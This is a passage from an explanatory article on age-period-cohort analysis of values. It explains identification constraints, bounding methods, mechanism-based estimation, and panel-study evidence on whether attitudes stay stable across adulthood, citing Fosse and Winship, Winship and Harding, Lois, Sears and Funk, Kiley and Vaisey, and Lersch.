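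The random-walk model did much better, recovering 10 cases. It failed in three, all of which had trends in age, period and cohort at once. But the artificial data made the task easier, because Matsumoto gave each effect that had a slope a small zigzag as well and left the flat effects smooth. The zigzags are curvature, which can be estimated from the data, so they marked the effects that had slopes. Real trends may not have such a marker. Matsumoto acknowledges that he did not try other patterns of curvature, and concludes that no single method suits every case.

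### How to recognise each constraint

The methods section of a study usually gives the constraint away, even when the researchers never mention one.

| What the reader finds | What the study assumes |
|---|---|
| Only two of age, survey year and birth year in the model | The missing variable has no slope |
| A gap between young and old in one survey, described as a gap between generations | Ageing has no effect |
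| A flat line for one cohort, described as proof that its members' values did not change | Age and period effects did not cancel |
| Two groups of the same variable with identical coefficients | Those groups do not differ at all |
| Broad generations alongside exact ages and years | Nothing changes within a generation |
| "Intrinsic estimator", "ridge regression", "principal components" or "partial least squares" | The true effects are the smallest ones, under the chosen coding scheme |
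| "Hierarchical", "multilevel", "cross-classified" or "random effects" for cohorts | The cohort slope is zero or close to it |
| A "random walk" or "smoothing" prior | Neighbouring groups have similar effects |

Another sign, which is easy to miss, is a variable with two groups missing from the table of results. A regression normally leaves out only one group of each variable for comparison, so the software may have automatically set the effects of the two missing groups equal. Luo and Hodges note that some programs respond to the identification problem by arbitrarily dropping a column of the data and continuing with the estimation.

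A study may also replace birth year or survey year with a more specific variable, such as years of schooling or the unemployment rate. This assumes that the substitute captures everything that matters about the variable it replaces.

A reader who knows which constraint a study used can calculate the other solutions by simple addition. Suppose a study of support for free speech uses random cohort effects and reports slopes per decade of −2 for age, +6 for period and 0 for cohort. Adding any number to both the age and cohort slopes, and subtracting it from the period slope, gives another solution that fits. If ageing has no effect, the slopes are 0, +4 and +2, so generations differ. If there is no period trend, they are +4, 0 and +6, and the cohort slope is the largest of the three. The survey answers fit all three solutions equally well, so the study's finding that generations are alike came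 from its use of random cohort effects.

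## Setting bounds from assumptions that can be defended

Survey answers alone can't narrow the line of solutions, but knowledge from elsewhere can. Nobody knows exactly how much ageing changes support for free speech, but few people would believe that it changes support by 40 points every decade. Bounding uses assumptions about the sign, size or shape of an effect to keep one stretch of the line and discard the rest, which gives a range of answers instead of a single one.

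### The procedure

*Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) sets out the method. It builds on the economist Charles Manski's work on partial identification, which concerns what researchers can conclude when even an unlimited sample would not give a single answer.

The researcher first fits a model that separates the slope of each effect from its curvature, then reports the two sums that the data determine: the age slope plus the period slope, and the cohort slope plus the period slope.

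These two sums determine the line of solutions, which the researcher draws on a graph. Fosse and Winship put the period slope on the horizontal axis, the age slope on the left vertical axis and the cohort slope on the right. All three slopes fit on a two-dimensional graph because the age and cohort slopes always differ by the same known amount.

The researcher adds assumptions only at this stage. Each one rules out part of the line, and the ends of the remaining segment give the lowest and highest possible values of each slope. Adding the curvature back turns these ranges into bands, which show all the age, period and cohort patterns consistent with the data and the assumptions.

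### Bounds for the invented table

In the invented table, support stays the same within each cohort and rises by ten points per 20 years at any given age. The age and period slopes therefore add up to 0, and the period and cohort slopes add up to 10. So the period slope must be the age slope with its sign reversed, and the cohort slope must be the age slope plus ten.

Suppose a researcher assumes that ageing moves support by at most 4 points per 20 years in either direction. The cohort slope must then lie between 6 and 14. If the researcher also assumes that the period slope is not negative, meaning that nothing was steadily turning people of all ages against the value, then the age slope can't be positive, because the age and period slopes have to cancel. The cohort slope therefore can't be more than 10. Together the assumptions leave a cohort slope between 6 and 10, an age slope between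 −4 and 0 and a period slope between 0 and 4.

The range widens when either assumption is relaxed:

| Period slope | Age slope | Resulting cohort slope |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative | Between −4 and +4 | 6 to 10 |
| At least −2 | Between −4 and +4 | 6 to 12 |
| No assumption | Between −4 and +4 | 6 to 14 |
| Not negative | Between −8 and +8 | 2 to 10 |
| Not negative | Between −12 and +12 | −2 to 10 |
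| Not negative | No assumption | 10 or less |

Relaxing the period assumption raises only the top of the range, so the assumption isn't needed to tell whether generations differ. The ageing assumption matters much more. If ageing is allowed to move support by 12 points, the range includes zero, and the table no longer shows whether later generations are more supportive.

The cohort slope is zero when the age slope is −10. Anyone who denies that later cohorts are more supportive therefore has to believe that growing 20 years older lowers support for this value by at least ten points. That is an empirical claim that people who know the subject can debate. The hierarchical model's estimate of a zero cohort slope for this table depends on the same claim, but readers can't tell that from its output.

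Some combinations of assumptions contradict the data. If support had fallen within every cohort, age and period could not both have raised it. Fosse and Winship find a similar case in American arrests for homicide, where the sum of the age and period slopes is negative, so any theory in which both are positive must be wrong. Other combinations fit the data but do little to narrow the range of possible slopes. Assuming that the age and cohort slopes are both positive never bounds them on both sides, because the two slopes rise and fall together and both assumptions set only lower limits.

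### Effects that never fall

An assumption about shape can narrow the bounds more than an assumption about sign, because it uses the curvature. Suppose 40-year-olds in the invented table had scored three points higher in every survey, making their row 43, 53, 63. The age effect would then have a bump in the middle, but the two sums would be unchanged.

The assumption that ageing never lowers support rules out a fall between ages 40 and 60 as well as between 20 and 40. The bump by itself produces a fall of three points between 40 and 60, so the age slope must be at least +3 to cancel it. The cohort slope must then be at least 13, and the period slope −3 or lower. Without the bump, the assumption would imply only that the age slope was zero or more and the cohort slope at least 10.

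The slope must be at least large enough to offset the biggest fall in curvature from one group to the next. If there is no fall, the minimum slope is zero.

Fosse and Winship applied the rule to diagnoses of prostate cancer in nine areas of the United States between 1973 and 2013. They assumed that a man's risk never falls between the ages of 40 and 85, since exposures accumulate and cells repair themselves less well. On the scale of their model, this requires an age slope of at least 8.10. The age and period slopes add up to 7.34, so the period slope must be negative. The cohort slope is then at least 2.2, which means that, given this one assumption about ageing, men born later were more likely to be diagnosed.

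To set the other bound, they assumed that the period effect rose in at least one step, because screening had improved. This is a much weaker assumption than that it rose at every step. It puts the cohort slope between about 2.2 and 5.9.

Their homicide example is less reassuring, because its conclusion about generations depends entirely on an assumption about a single decade. They first assumed that the tendency to be arrested for homicide rises until the early twenties and falls afterwards, a pattern criminologists call the age-crime curve. This left a cohort slope anywhere between −1.45 and 1.43, so they could not tell whether later generations were more or less violent. They then replaced the second half of that assumption with another, that the period effect did not fall steadily from the early 1980s to the early 1990s, when crack cocaine was spreading. The range became −1.46 to −0.72,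 and they concluded that homicide had declined mainly because later generations commit fewer homicides.

### Where the assumptions come from

Fosse and Winship acknowledge that bounds are only as reliable as the theory used to set them. If the true age slope lies outside the assumed limits, the true cohort slope lies outside the reported range, and the survey data will not reveal the error. Bounds still have an advantage over the methods in the previous section, because readers can see the assumption and replace it.

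Medical researchers have good independent reasons to think that the risk of cancer rises with age, but researchers who study values have much weaker grounds for assumptions about ageing. They are still trying to find out whether people become more conservative as they age, and few theories predict how large the change should be. A defensible limit on the ageing effect may be so loose that the resulting range includes zero. The break-even point, which is how strong an ageing effect would have to be to overturn the result, is therefore often more useful than the range, since readers can judge for themselves how likely such an effect is.

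Sampling error also complicates assumptions about shape. The minimum slope depends only on the steepest fall between two neighbouring groups, and in a small survey that fall may be due to chance. If the three-point bump at age 40 came from an unlucky sample, the conclusion that the cohort slope is at least 13 is unsupported. Fosse and Winship suggest smoothing the curvature first. They also warn that bounds will be too narrow if researchers ignore sampling error, and recommend resampling the data to see how far the ends of the range move.

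### Measuring the causes

A limit on the ageing effect would be easier to defend if researchers could measure how ageing works. The oldest version of this idea is the proxy variable, a single measured quantity that stands in for age, period or cohort. For example, a study might use the unemployment rate in place of the survey year. This breaks the arithmetic link between age, period and cohort, because unemployment doesn't rise in a straight line with the calendar, but it leaves out any other way the year affects people's answers.

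Winship and Harding (2008), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*, extended the idea to several measured causes at once. They used a result by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who illustrates it with smoking. Comparing cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers could mislead if some unmeasured genetic factor makes people both smoke and develop cancer. But if smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, researchers can estimate how much smoking increases tar and how much tar increases cancer among people who smoke equally, then multiply the two estimates.

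Age can affect values through jobs, marriage and children, much as smoking can cause cancer through tar. People of the same age differ in whether they work or have children, so survey year and birth year don't determine these variables. Researchers can estimate how age changes each variable and how each variable changes a person's values, multiply the two estimates for each variable, and add the products to get the age effect. They can then use the two known sums, age plus period and period plus cohort, to find the period and cohort effects.

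This works only if researchers measure every route by which one of the three variables affects the outcome. They can choose which variable, and they don't need to measure any routes for the other two. Each route also has its own age-period-cohort problem, since employment, for example, might depend on age, survey year and birth year, so researchers usually assume that each route depends on at most two of the three.

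Winship and Harding applied the method to political alienation. They used data on 1,705 married white American men aged 29 to 56, who were interviewed in six presidential election years between 1956 and 1980 and asked whether they agreed that public officials don't care much what people like them think. In the first model, period affected alienation only through employment, age only through churchgoing, and cohort only through education. This model fitted far worse than one that was free to fit every age, period and cohort difference that can be estimated from the data, so the measured causes did not fully account for those differences.

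A fuller model added the Watergate scandal, the party of the president, the unemployment rate and cohort size, and it passed the same test. In this model, period mattered most. Winship and Harding compared men born in 1936–39 and interviewed in 1976 with men born in 1908–11 and interviewed in 1960. On the model's scale, period differences made the first group more alienated by 0.89, cohort differences made it less alienated by 0.16, and age made almost no difference. Nearly all of the cohort effect came from the later-born men's longer schooling. An analyst who saw only the cohort effect might have attributed it to political lessons learned in youth.

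Being able to test the model is valuable, but passing the test doesn't show that each variable measures the cause it is named after. The Watergate variable was 1 in the 1976 and 1980 surveys and 0 in the earlier ones, so it would have picked up anything else that distinguished those two years, such as inflation or the memory of Vietnam.

When the set of causes is incomplete, researchers can combine this method with bounding. Winship and Harding assumed that churchgoing depends on age and period but not on cohort. If it depends on all three, researchers cannot tell how much each contributes to the part of the effect that runs through churchgoing. But that part totals only about 0.06, so if all three contributions have the same sign, the period effect still lies between 0.85 and 0.90.

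### German attitudes to working mothers

In *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, the psychologist Julia Rohrer applied bounding to attitudes towards working mothers, using the German General Social Survey, a repeated cross-section. Her 2025 essay in the LIFE Newsletter explains the choices involved. The analyst might assume that the outcome falls with age overall, or only after a particular age. Rohrer notes that assuming a steady fall past a certain age, combined with the curvature, often narrows the range considerably. The analyst then plots a band of possible patterns for each of the three effects. Rohrer supplies the code for her German example, so readers who reject one of her assumptions can try another. *A Bounding Approach to Age–Period–Cohort Analysis* applies the method to another German survey to check whether changes in public concern about crime are period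 effects.

Lois (2020), in *Gender Role Attitudes in Germany, 1982-2016*, used the same survey series as Rohrer but measured causes. He used nine surveys with 26,389 respondents and analysed men and women in the former West and East separately. Three questions asked whether young children suffer when their mothers work. Another three measured traditional gender ideology, such as whether a wife should put her husband's career before her own. Respondents answered on a four-point scale.

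Lois measured the effect of age through two routes: whether respondents and their partners were working or studying, and whether they were married or had children at home. For example, West German women aged 29 to 46 were 8.6 percentage points less likely to work full time than women aged 18 to 28, and women in full-time work scored 0.363 points lower on traditional ideology than women without jobs. Multiplying these two figures gives an increase of 0.03 points through full-time work. Across all the routes he reports, age made West German women aged 62 and over about 0.3 points more traditional than the youngest group. The period effect was about twice as large and in the opposite direction, lowering scores by 0.61 points between 1982 and 2016.

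Lois found that West Germans stopped becoming more egalitarian from one cohort to the next with men born in the late 1950s and women born in the late 1960s, whereas earlier studies had found that each generation of Germans was more egalitarian than the last. Attitudes to working mothers followed a similar pattern among women. The most favourable West German women were born between 1941 and 1970, and East German women born after 1970 were more sceptical than those who had grown up in the communist state, where working mothers were the official ideal. Lois links the pattern to the rise and decline of the West German women's movement and of East Germany.

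Cohorts should differ in this way if early surroundings have a lasting effect, so it matters how much of the result the data can support. The surveys show that the cohort trend bends, but whether it is flat, rising or falling after the bend depends on whether Lois measured the whole effect of age.

His published figures for traditional ideology among West German women show how much the conclusion depends on this. Traditionalism fell by about 0.17 points per decade of birth between the cohorts of 1941–45 and 1961–65, then rose by about 0.05 points per decade up to the youngest cohort, born in 1986–98. If ageing also makes women less traditional by 0.1 points per decade, for reasons unrelated to jobs or families, the two slopes become −0.27 and −0.05, which means the move towards equality slowed but never stopped. If ageing instead makes women more traditional by a further 0.1 points per decade,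 the slopes become −0.07 and +0.15, which means the trend reversed sharply. The measured effect of age is only about 0.06 points per decade, so omitting an effect of similar size is enough to change the conclusion.

The same arithmetic probably explains part of the disagreement with earlier studies. Some of them left out age, and if ageing makes people more traditional, omitting it makes each new cohort look more egalitarian than it is.

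Lois relies on tests of fit to check that his two routes capture the whole effect of age. His models do well on three of the four measures he reports but fail the fourth, a chi-square test, which he discounts because it rejects nearly every model when the sample is large. But these tests can hardly detect the omission that matters here, a straight-line effect of age that the two routes miss. His model lets survey year and birth year affect attitudes directly, and age is the difference between them, so their estimated effects absorb the missing age effect and the model fits just as well. The tests can detect missed curvature in the age effect. Winship and Harding's fuller model is less exposed to this problem because it allows no direct effects of age, period or cohort, so a leftover slope in any one of them would worsen the fit.

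Lois also has to assume that birth year has no effect of its own on whether West German women work, and that survey year has none on whether people marry or have children. Both assumptions are debatable in a period when women's employment and marriage were changing fast. He points out that the surveys can't show whether parenthood makes people more traditional or traditional people are more likely to become parents.

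### When the effects do not add up

Bounding normally assumes that age, period and cohort effects add together, which Rohrer admits in the LIFE Newsletter may be unrealistic. This assumption is awkward for research on early values, because the impressionable years hypothesis implies that the same event affects 20-year-olds far more than 60-year-olds.

Suppose that an event in 1990 permanently raised support by six points, but only among people who were then about 30. In the invented table, the cohort born in 1960 would score 50 in 1980 and 56 in both later surveys. An additive model cannot represent this, because the cohort's advantage is missing from the first survey. The four-cell sum from the table's top left corner would put the 1960 cohort three points above the line through its neighbours, while the same sum from the bottom right corner would put it six points above. If the effects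 were additive, the two figures would agree, apart from sampling error.

Researchers can use disagreements of this kind to detect some interactions before they set any bounds, but not all of them. For instance, if the strength of an age effect changes steadily with the calendar year, the four-cell sums will all be off by the same amount, and the interaction will look like smooth curvature in one of the three effects.

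### Describing cohorts without separating the effects

Rohrer also suggests that researchers consider giving up on separating the effects, since people can grow older only as time passes. They can instead study more direct causes, such as schooling or changes in health, for their own sake, or describe what happened to each cohort, an approach that Fosse and Winship developed in their 2023 article *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*.

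A description can still be informative. In the earlier example where tolerance rises by three points per 20 years within each cohort and by ten at any given age, people are seven points more tolerant than those born 20 years earlier when both answer in the same year. If the population's mix of ages stays the same, overall tolerance rises by ten points in 20 years. Three of these points come from people changing their answers and seven from later cohorts replacing earlier ones. This division requires no assumption about slopes and is the same for every point on the line of solutions. In the original table, all ten points come from replacement.

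This may be enough for anyone who wants to know how a country's opinions changed. It also answers a limited version of the persistence question: whether a cohort's average view stayed the same. It can't show whether the cohort would have kept that view in a different period of history, and researchers easily slip from the first claim to the second. Lois describes a study by Lee and colleagues that divided the change in German gender attitudes between 1982 and 2004 in much this way, but treated the two parts as period and cohort effects, which is correct only if ageing has no effect on the attitudes.

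## Following the same people over time

Panel studies let researchers count individual changes that a cohort's average can hide. Researchers surveyed American high school students and their parents in 1965, then surveyed the students again in 1973, 1982 and 1997. Three political scientists later analysed the 935 students who remained in the panel. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time*, three-quarters of them had stable political beliefs, and four-fifths of the others had become more conservative. This means about 20 percent of the group moved to the right and 5 percent to the left. Surveying a new sample of the cohort each time would have shown only the net movement.

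The panel does not show why more people moved right than left, because age and period effects are still mixed within a single cohort. Its members aged 32 years between 1965 and 1997, while American politics also changed a great deal.

### Keeping one's place

Many researchers therefore study rank-order stability, which is how much people keep their positions relative to one another between two measurements. They usually measure it with a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. Suppose five people score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on support for free speech, and 20 years later each scores 15 points higher. The correlation is 1 whether the scores rose because people grew older or because they lived through those particular years.

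Rank-order stability avoids mixing age and period effects only because it leaves out any change that everyone shares. It therefore can't distinguish between explanations that differ only in their shared effects. All three explanations of the invented table in the first section imply perfect rank-order stability within each cohort, as long as ageing and period effects move everyone by the same amount. If the five people had all lost ten points instead, they would still have kept their ranks, but none would have kept their original level of support. In a grant application listed on Grantome, a researcher who studies lifelong attitudes separates the consistency of individual differences from the constancy of levels within cohorts, and remarks that past research has mostly looked at one kind of stability at a time.

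A high correlation also doesn't show when people learned a value or why they still hold it. People who were liberal at 30 and are still liberal at 60 might have become liberal at 10 or at 28. They may have kept the view because they formed it young, or because their family, friends and work have encouraged it ever since.

### The Bennington women

The best-known study of this kind began in the 1930s at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont. Most of its students came from wealthy, conservative families, while most of its teachers supported Roosevelt's New Deal. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb asked the students whom they preferred in the 1936 presidential election. Among first-year students, 62 percent chose the Republican, Alf Landon, compared with 43 percent of second-year students and 15 percent of third- and fourth-year students. In all three groups, 60 to 70 percent of the parents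 preferred Landon, so the older students had not simply come from more liberal homes.

Newcomb and his colleagues found many of the women again around 1960. About 60 percent preferred Kennedy to Nixon, although their social class voted mostly Republican. The women had also largely kept their order from most liberal to most conservative. Among the quarter who were most liberal when they left college, 30 of 33 preferred Kennedy, compared with 11 of 33 in the most conservative quarter. In 1984, when the women were in their sixties and seventies, Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb surveyed them again. They found that 73 percent preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan, compared with about a quarter of American women of similar age and education.

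These results count against the idea that values learned in childhood last for life, since many of the students abandoned their parents' politics at around 20. They fit the impressionable years hypothesis much better. First-year students preferred Landon nearly as strongly as their parents did, which suggests that most of the women who chose this experimental college were not unusually liberal from the start.

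A harder objection is that the women chose their later surroundings. Newcomb found that those who stayed liberal had mostly married men who shared their politics and had made friends who did too, while those who returned to conservatism tended to have conservative husbands and friends. College may have given the women who stayed liberal lasting values, or it may have only moved them in that direction, with decades among like-minded husbands and friends keeping them liberal.

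The objection has limits. A liberal graduate may marry a liberal man because of the politics she learned at college, and her surroundings would then be one way the early value lasts. The two accounts make different predictions about someone who moves into new surroundings without choosing them. Studies that only follow people who choose their own surroundings can't test those predictions, so researchers look for events that change people's lives by chance, such as a draft lottery.

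### Correcting for unreliable answers

Some people in a panel also give different answers without having changed their views. They may misread a question, or waver between "agree" and "strongly agree". This measurement error lowers the correlation between answers in two surveys, which makes values look less stable than they are.

The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. If reliability is the same in both surveys and the errors are unrelated, the observed correlation between the surveys equals the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. For example, if the true correlation is 0.9 among both young and old, but the question has a reliability of 0.6 among the young and 0.8 among the old, the observed correlations are 0.54 for the young and 0.72 for the old. The young then seem to change much more than the old,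 although the two groups differ only in how reliably they answer.

Researchers can distinguish error from real change with three surveys, but not with two, if they also assume that a person's view in the third survey depends on the view in the first only through the view in the second. The true correlation between the first and third surveys is then the product of the true correlations between neighbouring surveys. Real change accumulates from one survey to the next, while error lowers every observed correlation by the same factor. Researchers find this factor, called the reliability, by multiplying the two observed correlations between neighbouring surveys and dividing by the observed correlation between the first and third. If these are 0.54, 0.54 and 0.486, the reliability is 0.54 × 0.54 ÷ 0.486 = 0.6. Dividing 0.54 by 0.6 gives the true correlation between neighbouring surveys, 0.9.

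Krosnick and Alwin used statistical models to estimate stability separately from unreliability in American election panels. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five three-wave panels and found that questions with more response options tended to be more reliable.

The correction treats all short-lived change as error. If someone loses faith in the banks after a scandal and regains it before the next interview, they really changed their mind twice, but the formula counts this as an unreliable answer. This is reasonable for research on lasting values, although "true stability" then means the stability of whatever outlasts the gap between surveys.

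### Whether stability rises with age

If values become fixed early in life, rank-order stability should be lower among young adults than among older people. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *Aging, cohorts, and the stability of sociopolitical orientations over the life span*, tested this with surveys that interviewed the same people three times. According to a 2014 blog summary of the paper, the youngest adults did have the least stable attitudes overall, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and stability had no general relationship with age. Symbolic attitudes, which people supposedly acquire early and care about strongly, were no more stable than others.

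Party identification was an exception. When Alwin and Krosnick looked at cohorts separately, they found that party loyalties were least stable among young adults and became more stable with age. The intensity of those loyalties became less stable with age.

*Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions* (Sears and Funk, 1999) followed one group for much longer. Its data came from a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman had begun with highly intelligent Californian children. The study recorded the party identification and ideology of 1,272 people on up to four occasions between 1940 and 1977, from about age 30 to retirement. The correlation between one measurement and the next was about 0.80, and over the full 37 years it was 0.65. On party identification, 59 percent never changed position, and another 6 percent changed but ended where they had started. The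 figures for ideology were 42 and 12 percent. People's positions became more stable as they aged.

The identification problem also affects the age patterns in these studies, because stability can itself have age, period and cohort effects. Alwin and Krosnick's younger respondents also belonged to later cohorts, and Sears and Funk's respondents grew older as the period changed from the 1940s to the 1970s. Both studies found that party identification became more stable with age. Without an age effect, later cohorts would have to be less stable than earlier ones, while stability increased over the years for everyone. This is possible, but it requires two separate trends in opposite directions, so the agreement between the studies is some evidence of an age effect. The studies do not agree in this way about attitudes in general.

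Sears and Funk acknowledge that their respondents were unusually intelligent and that the party system was steady for most of the period. Party loyalty may last longer when the parties change little. PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump's rise* describes a more recent study of three American panels, covering the less settled years from 2011 to 2020.

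Their study also found that respondents' racial attitudes from 1940 predicted their party and ideology less and less well up to 1960, when politicians paid little attention to race. By 1977 those same attitudes predicted both better than they had in 1940. Some people's partisanship had changed because their racial attitudes had persisted and the political agenda had made them relevant again. Sears and Funk conclude that early learning does not last automatically. In their view, party loyalty lasts partly because every election campaign reinforces it.

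### Settled dispositions and active updating

A correlation between two surveys combines changes that last with changes that fade. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, proposed a way to tell them apart. "Personal culture" is their term for a person's attitudes, beliefs, values and habits. They compare two models of how someone answers the same question year after year:

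Active updating: this answer = last answer + new influences

Settled dispositions: this answer = fixed personal baseline + new influences

In the active updating model, new influences have lasting effects. If a man becomes more favourable to working mothers after his sister takes a job, any later change starts from that new position. In the settled dispositions model, his answer may shift for a while, but it returns to his baseline. Someone with no real opinion who answers at random also fits this model, because none of the changes in his answers last.

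Three surveys, or waves, are enough to compare the models. If people update, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does, because it is more recent. If they have fixed baselines, the first and second answers are equally good evidence of the baseline, so they should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two possibilities in one equation:

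expected answer in wave 3 = α + φβ × (answer in wave 2) + (1 − φ)β × (answer in wave 1)

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The quantity of interest is φ, the share of the predictive weight that falls on wave 2. It is 0.5 if dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more important.

These invented correlations show how the test works:

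| What is happening | Waves 1 and 2 | Waves 2 and 3 | Waves 1 and 3 | Weight on wave 1 | Weight on wave 2 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled dispositions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Active updating, no error | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Active updating, with error | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.486 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

In the first row, people's baselines account for half of the variation in answers, and passing influences or mistakes account for the other half. Any two waves share only the baselines, so their correlation is 0.5 however far apart they are. In the second row, neighbouring waves have a correlation of 0.7, so the outer waves have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Once the second answer is known, the first doesn't help predict the third, so wave 1 gets no weight. Neighbouring waves have a lower correlation in the first row, where there is no lasting change,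 so a researcher with only two waves could easily misread that lower correlation as evidence of changing values.

The third row is the example used earlier for measurement error, with a true correlation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.6. Everyone in it is updating, and nobody has a fixed baseline. But φ is only 0.59, because the second answer is an unreliable guide to the person's current view, so the first answer helps to correct it and receives much of the weight. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that error pushes φ towards 0.5. A value just above 0.5 could therefore come from a few people changing for good or from everyone changing slowly while answering unreliably. If the true correlation over each two-year interval stayed at 0.9, it would fall to 0.35 over 20 years, which is too low to count as persistence.

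### Results from the General Social Survey

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the American General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey ran three panels, interviewing the adults in each one three times over about four years. For 75 questions, or about 40 percent, fixing φ at 0.5 gave the better model under a criterion that penalises extra complexity, so the answers to these questions gave no evidence of lasting change. Across all 183 questions, most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

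Kiley and Vaisey illustrate the size of the effect with a question about whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all the changes had been temporary, about half of them would have given the new answer again in the third wave. In fact, 147 did, about 18 more than expected, and they conclude that less than 1 percent of the sample showed lasting change.

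This calculation probably gives only half the true number. Suppose x people changed permanently. All of them would repeat the new answer, and so would half of the remaining 257 − x. The total is 147 when x is 37, and 37 people are 1.6 percent of the sample. That share is still small, but it covers only two years.

Lasting change was relatively common in party identification and in answers to all six questions about gay rights, which leading politicians were changing their positions on at the time. But people over 30 made hardly any lasting changes in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. Public habits such as churchgoing also changed more durably than private opinions, perhaps because new churchgoers make friends who expect them to keep attending.

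Age mattered less consistently than theories of early learning suggest. Kiley and Vaisey found a robust age difference in only 22 of the 108 questions that showed any sign of lasting change. Lasting change was more common among younger people on 14 of the 22, including trust in others and political ideology, and among older people on the other eight. One of the eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may not think about much until they face the decision.

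Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, returned to the same questions but fitted models to the averages, variances and covariances of all three waves, rather than predicting only the third answer. They also analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. A settled dispositions model fitted best in 71 percent of these and an active updating model in 16 percent. The rest were inconclusive.

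For 69 of the 176 questions that appeared in all three panels, every panel favoured settled dispositions. (One sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly attributes the 69 to active updating, contradicting the results.) Every panel favoured active updating for only three questions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun in the home. The gun question is a useful check because a gun stays in the house until somebody removes it, and the method correctly classified it as updating.

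Another 58 questions favoured each model in at least one panel. Some of these disagreements may reflect real events between 2006 and 2014, but small samples must account for others. With about 750 respondents per panel, as on the abortion question, and the correlations in the third row of the table, Kiley and Vaisey's original test would favour settled dispositions about three times out of four, even though everyone was updating. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that samples of this size can miss change at a low rate. They are right that large, lasting shifts were rare on most questions, but failing to detect updating does not show that none occurred.

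Like rank-order stability, both methods miss changes that everyone shares. If everybody had become equally more tolerant between waves, the shift would have been included in the constant α, leaving φ unchanged. Vaisey and Kiley tested for this by fitting a stricter model in which the average answer also stays the same. It fitted acceptably in 83 percent of cases, so shared shifts were mostly small, although a slow trend would produce little change in four years.

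People who change their minds may be more likely to drop out of the panels, in which case the study will miss some lasting change. Respondents may also repeat earlier answers to seem consistent, but Kiley and Vaisey doubt that this happened often, because people contradicted themselves too frequently.

### Settled before the survey or before adulthood

Vaisey and Kiley conclude that most survey responses reflect dispositions that people developed "prior to adulthood". Their data can't establish this, because the panels began with people aged 18 or over and lasted about four years. Steady answers over that period show only that a view formed before the panel began. A woman who changed her mind about abortion at 35 and joined a panel at 55 would count as settled, even though she formed that view as an adult.

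Low rates of change can also add up over a lifetime. If 1.6 percent of people make a lasting change on some question every two years, and the changes fall on people at random, then 28 percent will have made at least one after 40 years. In a four-year panel taken from those 40 years, almost everyone would still appear settled.

The youngest respondents provide the most relevant evidence. If 18-year-olds already showed no lasting change in their views, those views would probably have formed earlier. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest this for many questions about abortion, race, gender and civil liberties. For political ideology and trust in other people, lasting change continued until about 30, so those views had not settled before adulthood. In the 2020 paper, they acknowledge that they cannot observe anyone under 18 and call for more surveys of children and adolescents.

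A value may also be settled only because nothing has challenged it. Vaisey and Kiley accept that attitudes that looked settled in their panels might change permanently in different circumstances, and the gay rights questions suggest they are right.

### What longer panels show

Sears and Funk's figures allow a rough version of the same test over 37 years. If respondents had fixed baselines, the correlation between the first and last measurements should have been about the same as between neighbouring ones, 0.80. If they updated and answered without error, it should have been 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.51. The reported figure was 0.65, which could result from updating with a reliability of 0.89 or from a mixture of fixed baselines and lasting changes. Fixed baselines alone could not explain it, so even this very stable group made some lasting changes.

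The sociologist Philipp Lersch challenged Kiley and Vaisey's conclusion with longer panels. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), he analysed 428 measures from six panel studies in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The measures spanned 3 to 36 years and 3 to 18 waves. He proposed a "life course adaption model", in which early experience has lasting effects but people can still change as they marry, have children or move through other stages of life.

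The model gives each person a starting level and a straight-line slope. The average slope still mixes age and period, but differences between people's slopes show that some of them changed relative to others. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, summarise the results. Lersch's model of lasting change fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures and settled dispositions for 112, while the other 19 were inconclusive. None favoured the active updating model. The average change was small, at about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. (A standard deviation measures the typical distance between a person's score and the average.)

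Lersch concluded that people keep changing throughout adulthood, whereas Kiley and Vaisey had concluded that lasting change was uncommon. Their findings are closer than these conclusions suggest, and they disagree mainly over whether to emphasise that change happens or that there is little of it. Kiley and Vaisey found some sign of updating on most questions, and Lersch found that lasting changes were small compared with the differences between people.

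Edelmann and colleagues therefore tried to measure how much change there was. They fitted Lersch's model to 609 questions from his six panel studies and the General Social Survey. For each question, they excluded short-term fluctuation and calculated how much of the remaining variation came from people changing during the panel rather than from lasting differences between people. The median share was 9.4 percent and the highest was 26 percent. On more than 80 percent of the General Social Survey questions, change accounted for a smaller share among college graduates than among other respondents, although this may reflect who goes to college rather than any effect of college. In a revised abstract, they write that the field has converged on the view that most attitudes and values show low rates of lasting change in adulthood.

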